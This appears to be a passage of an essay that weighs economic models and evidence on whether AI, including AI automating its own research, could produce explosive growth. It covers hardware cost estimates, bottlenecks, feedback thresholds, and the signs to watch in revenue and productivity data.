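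In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth even with technology held fixed. Firms can buy AI workers at c dollars each, and growth exceeds 30% a year when c is below s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output the economy saves. They estimate c from the cost of hardware that matches the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, that hardware costs about $15,000 at the prices they used, and saving 20% of output is enough. Many Western countries have saved that much.

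This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Nordhaus uses 10^18 operations a second, a thousand times more, which would make each AI worker cost $15 million. No saving rate could then produce 30% growth. Hardware prices would have to fall a thousandfold first, which might take about a decade if they fell as fast as they did between 1940 and 2014. So the disagreement may affect when explosive growth happens more than whether it does, but only if that price trend continues.

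Hanson built a growth model of this kind in 2001. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, machines at first do only the jobs they are best at and eventually do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, so the economy doubles about every two years. Hanson chose cautious values for the model. Both the model and his historical method predict much faster growth, but the model's doubling time is about fifty times longer than the two weeks he got from history.

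The most recent model allows for several fields of research that help one another. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of new software improvements by 0.6%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises it by another 0.5%. Suppose also that the rate of new chip improvements rises by 0.6% for each 1% improvement in chips and by 0.5% for each 1% improvement in software. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because each 1% improvement raises the rate of new improvements by less than 1%. If both fields improve by 1%, the rate in each rises by 1.1%, and progress in both speeds up.

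Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. For any number of fields, a matrix can list how strongly each field responds to each of the others, and the condition is that its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes the model's output infinite within six years. The low 5% figure is surprising because it means most of the economy could still depend on people when the acceleration begins.

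### Counting the same history twice

A forecaster who starts from the historical series and then adds these models may use the same history twice, because the long acceleration of growth that produced the 14% prior is also used to support the models. Erdil and Besiroglu defend their preferred growth theory partly on the grounds that it explains why growth accelerated before the twentieth century, why that acceleration ended when population growth slowed, and why the leading economies have never sustained growth much above 3% a year. Davidson likewise uses growth theory, together with falling birth rates, to explain both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth.

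Suppose someone reaches a factor of 6 by combining a factor of 3 from measurements of AI with a factor of 2 from the theory's success in explaining the past. If their 14% prior already takes that past into account, they should multiply the odds by only 3, which raises the probability to 33% instead of 49%.

Parts of the models don't rely on ancient history. The estimate of 0.32 comes from American productivity data, and the hardware prices are market prices. One can also trust the models' arithmetic without believing that they explain the last ten thousand years. Erdil and Besiroglu think their basic argument would remain persuasive even if the theory explained economic history badly.

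The historical prior also conflicts with the growth theory. The 14% figure is based on the assumption that growth comes in separate modes that end at random, while the theory implies smooth acceleration as long as people or machines can multiply. A forecaster who finds both plausible should calculate a probability under each and average the two, because taking the prior from one and the Bayes factor from the other mixes incompatible accounts of why growth changes.

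Measurements of AI can overlap in the same way. High scores on programming tests and reports that AI writes most of a company's code might each justify a factor of 3 on their own. But multiplying them to get 9 would overstate the evidence. A system that does well on programming tests will probably write a lot of code, so the reports add little to the test scores.

### What could hold growth back

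The main economic objection is that a few tasks AI can't do may limit total output. Suppose production needs ten kinds of work in fixed proportions, with a tenth of all workers doing each. If AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost, everyone can move to the tenth, and output can rise tenfold but no further. Spread over twenty years, that would be extraordinary growth of about 12% a year, but it would be a one-time increase, not a new growth mode.

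Automation may continue past nine-tenths of the work, though. If AI then takes over nine-tenths of what remains, output can rise tenfold again. How fast the economy grows depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks, which is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Nobody has shown that it would advance that fast. The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and people may still want a human to do some of them.

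Ideas also become harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that each 1% increase in research effort eventually yields 1.2–1.9% more progress in three areas of AI, compared with 0.32% for the American economy as a whole. A return above 1% lets AI research speed itself up once machines do all of it. If the return stayed as high as estimated and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The economy-wide figure is no reason to expect the same in medicine or farming, where AI would speed up research only by adding researchers.

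Even in AI research, other inputs may run short. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited data available suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed, because researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. Training data may also run short. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may need slow and costly experiments.

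Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. At Hanson's figure of one doubling every two weeks, the economy would grow about 90-fold in that time, so new equipment and products would have to appear far faster than AI companies now produce new models. Growth of 30% a year would be much easier to achieve, and Erdil and Besiroglu find that it remains possible in their model even if investments take a few years to pay off.

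Politics could also slow the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but think this would generally require lasting cooperation among governments that each have a strong incentive to defect.

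Supporters complain that many objections lack numbers. A critic may say that land or energy will limit growth without saying whether the limit allows 5% a year or 50%. The complaint is fair, because a limit that rules out a two-week doubling time could still allow growth ten times faster than today's. But the supporters' own numbers are often fragile too, as the estimates of the brain show. Economists still disagree widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast forecasts of more than 30% growth a year with Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

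### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. The company was measuring its own work, and these figures don't measure how much faster that work gets done.

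Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether this is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They set the first at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and on that scale the third quantity is about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

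Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point, which compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. The fourfold figure comes from a more recent survey, in which Anthropic's engineers said how much more productive a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, and that the gain in research as a whole is smaller than the gain on engineering tasks. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

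The gap between 9% and 15% is within the uncertainty of the inputs. With a return to research of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to 8%, which AI research has already crossed. But a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is 2–4% per point, well below these thresholds. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the latest systems could be adding more.

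Better data could change the first quantity too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but algorithms are not improving much faster, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Their judgment adds only a little evidence, because the papers share authors. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both Chan's paper and the 2026 growth model, and Basil Halperin co-wrote the growth model and Cunningham's paper. Some of Chan's other co-authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they know the subject unusually well but also have a stake in it.

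*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a condition from how fast AI is taking over research tasks, and estimates that speed from the length of the tasks AI can complete. This approach may be easier to check than most earlier models, which describe what would happen once AI does all AI research, because researchers can observe task length now, before full automation.

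Even a clear acceleration in AI research might fade. Suppose a system's running cost has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one. If AI makes that part free, the total cost halves and further work on that part saves nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services that people want. Narrow abilities could accelerate for years while broad ones advance at the old pace, so a rising score on an AI test is not enough to establish a growth transition.

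### Signs to look for in the economy

So far, AI has changed output much less than it has changed AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. The mildest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

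This absence of measurable growth is weak evidence against a transition in the next half-century, because we would expect a transition thirty years away to have almost no effect on today's output figures. Suppose the chance of seeing such ordinary figures is 85% if a transition is coming within two doublings and 98% if it isn't. The 14% prior then falls only to 12%. The same figures are much stronger evidence against a transition in the next two or three years.

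A modest rise in growth would also be weak evidence of a new transition, since even a return to the 5% a year of the 1960s would be within the normal range for the industrial era. Investment can mislead too. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, but building data centres counts as output in the year of construction, whether or not the AI inside them ever makes other work more productive.

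Nordhaus proposed tests that examine the components of total growth. He asked whether cheap information can replace other goods, since people also need things computers can't produce, such as food. If an economy spends half its income on information and half on handicrafts, and the relative price of information halves, the effect depends on how easily one substitutes for the other. If they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, information's share of spending falls to 41%. As the price keeps falling, handicrafts take up a growing share of spending, and overall growth slows towards the handicraft sector's rate. If the elasticity is 2, information's share rises to 67%, and overall growth moves towards the information sector's rate.

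Nordhaus applied this test to 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Spending tended to shift towards categories whose prices were rising, as happens when goods are poor substitutes, so cheaper information was not taking over the economy. He also showed that good substitutes in consumption could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest sector. For growth to increase without limit, information would have to replace labour and materials in production. Firms would then spend a growing share of their costs on computing, and productivity growth would rise year after year. He concluded from the tests he ran that a singularity was not near.

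Nordhaus's data end before the present generation of AI, and AI now behaves differently from most of the goods he studied. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the computing needed to train a system of given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Spending on AI is rising as it becomes cheaper, as it would if demand were elastic. Nordhaus pointed out that one sector with elastic demand would be enough if it came to dominate consumption. But a new product often sells fast at first because most people don't have it yet, and AI is also getting better, so this is much weaker evidence than a shift across the whole economy would be.

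On Hanson's account, a new sector grows at the rate the whole economy will later reach, even while it is too small to affect total growth. Revenue that triples every year doubles in under eight months. If AI is that sector, its growth so far suggests that the world economy will double about thirty times as fast as it does today, but about sixteen times more slowly than if it doubled every two weeks. However, most fast-growing sectors slow down long before they dominate the economy, and AI companies still pay for much of their expansion with investors' money instead of revenue.

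We will soon see whether AI revenue growth slows down. If AI revenue were 0.1% of world output and tripled every year, it would reach 1% in about two years, 10% in about four, and the whole of today's world output in a little over six. Before then, either AI revenue will grow much more slowly or world output will grow much faster.
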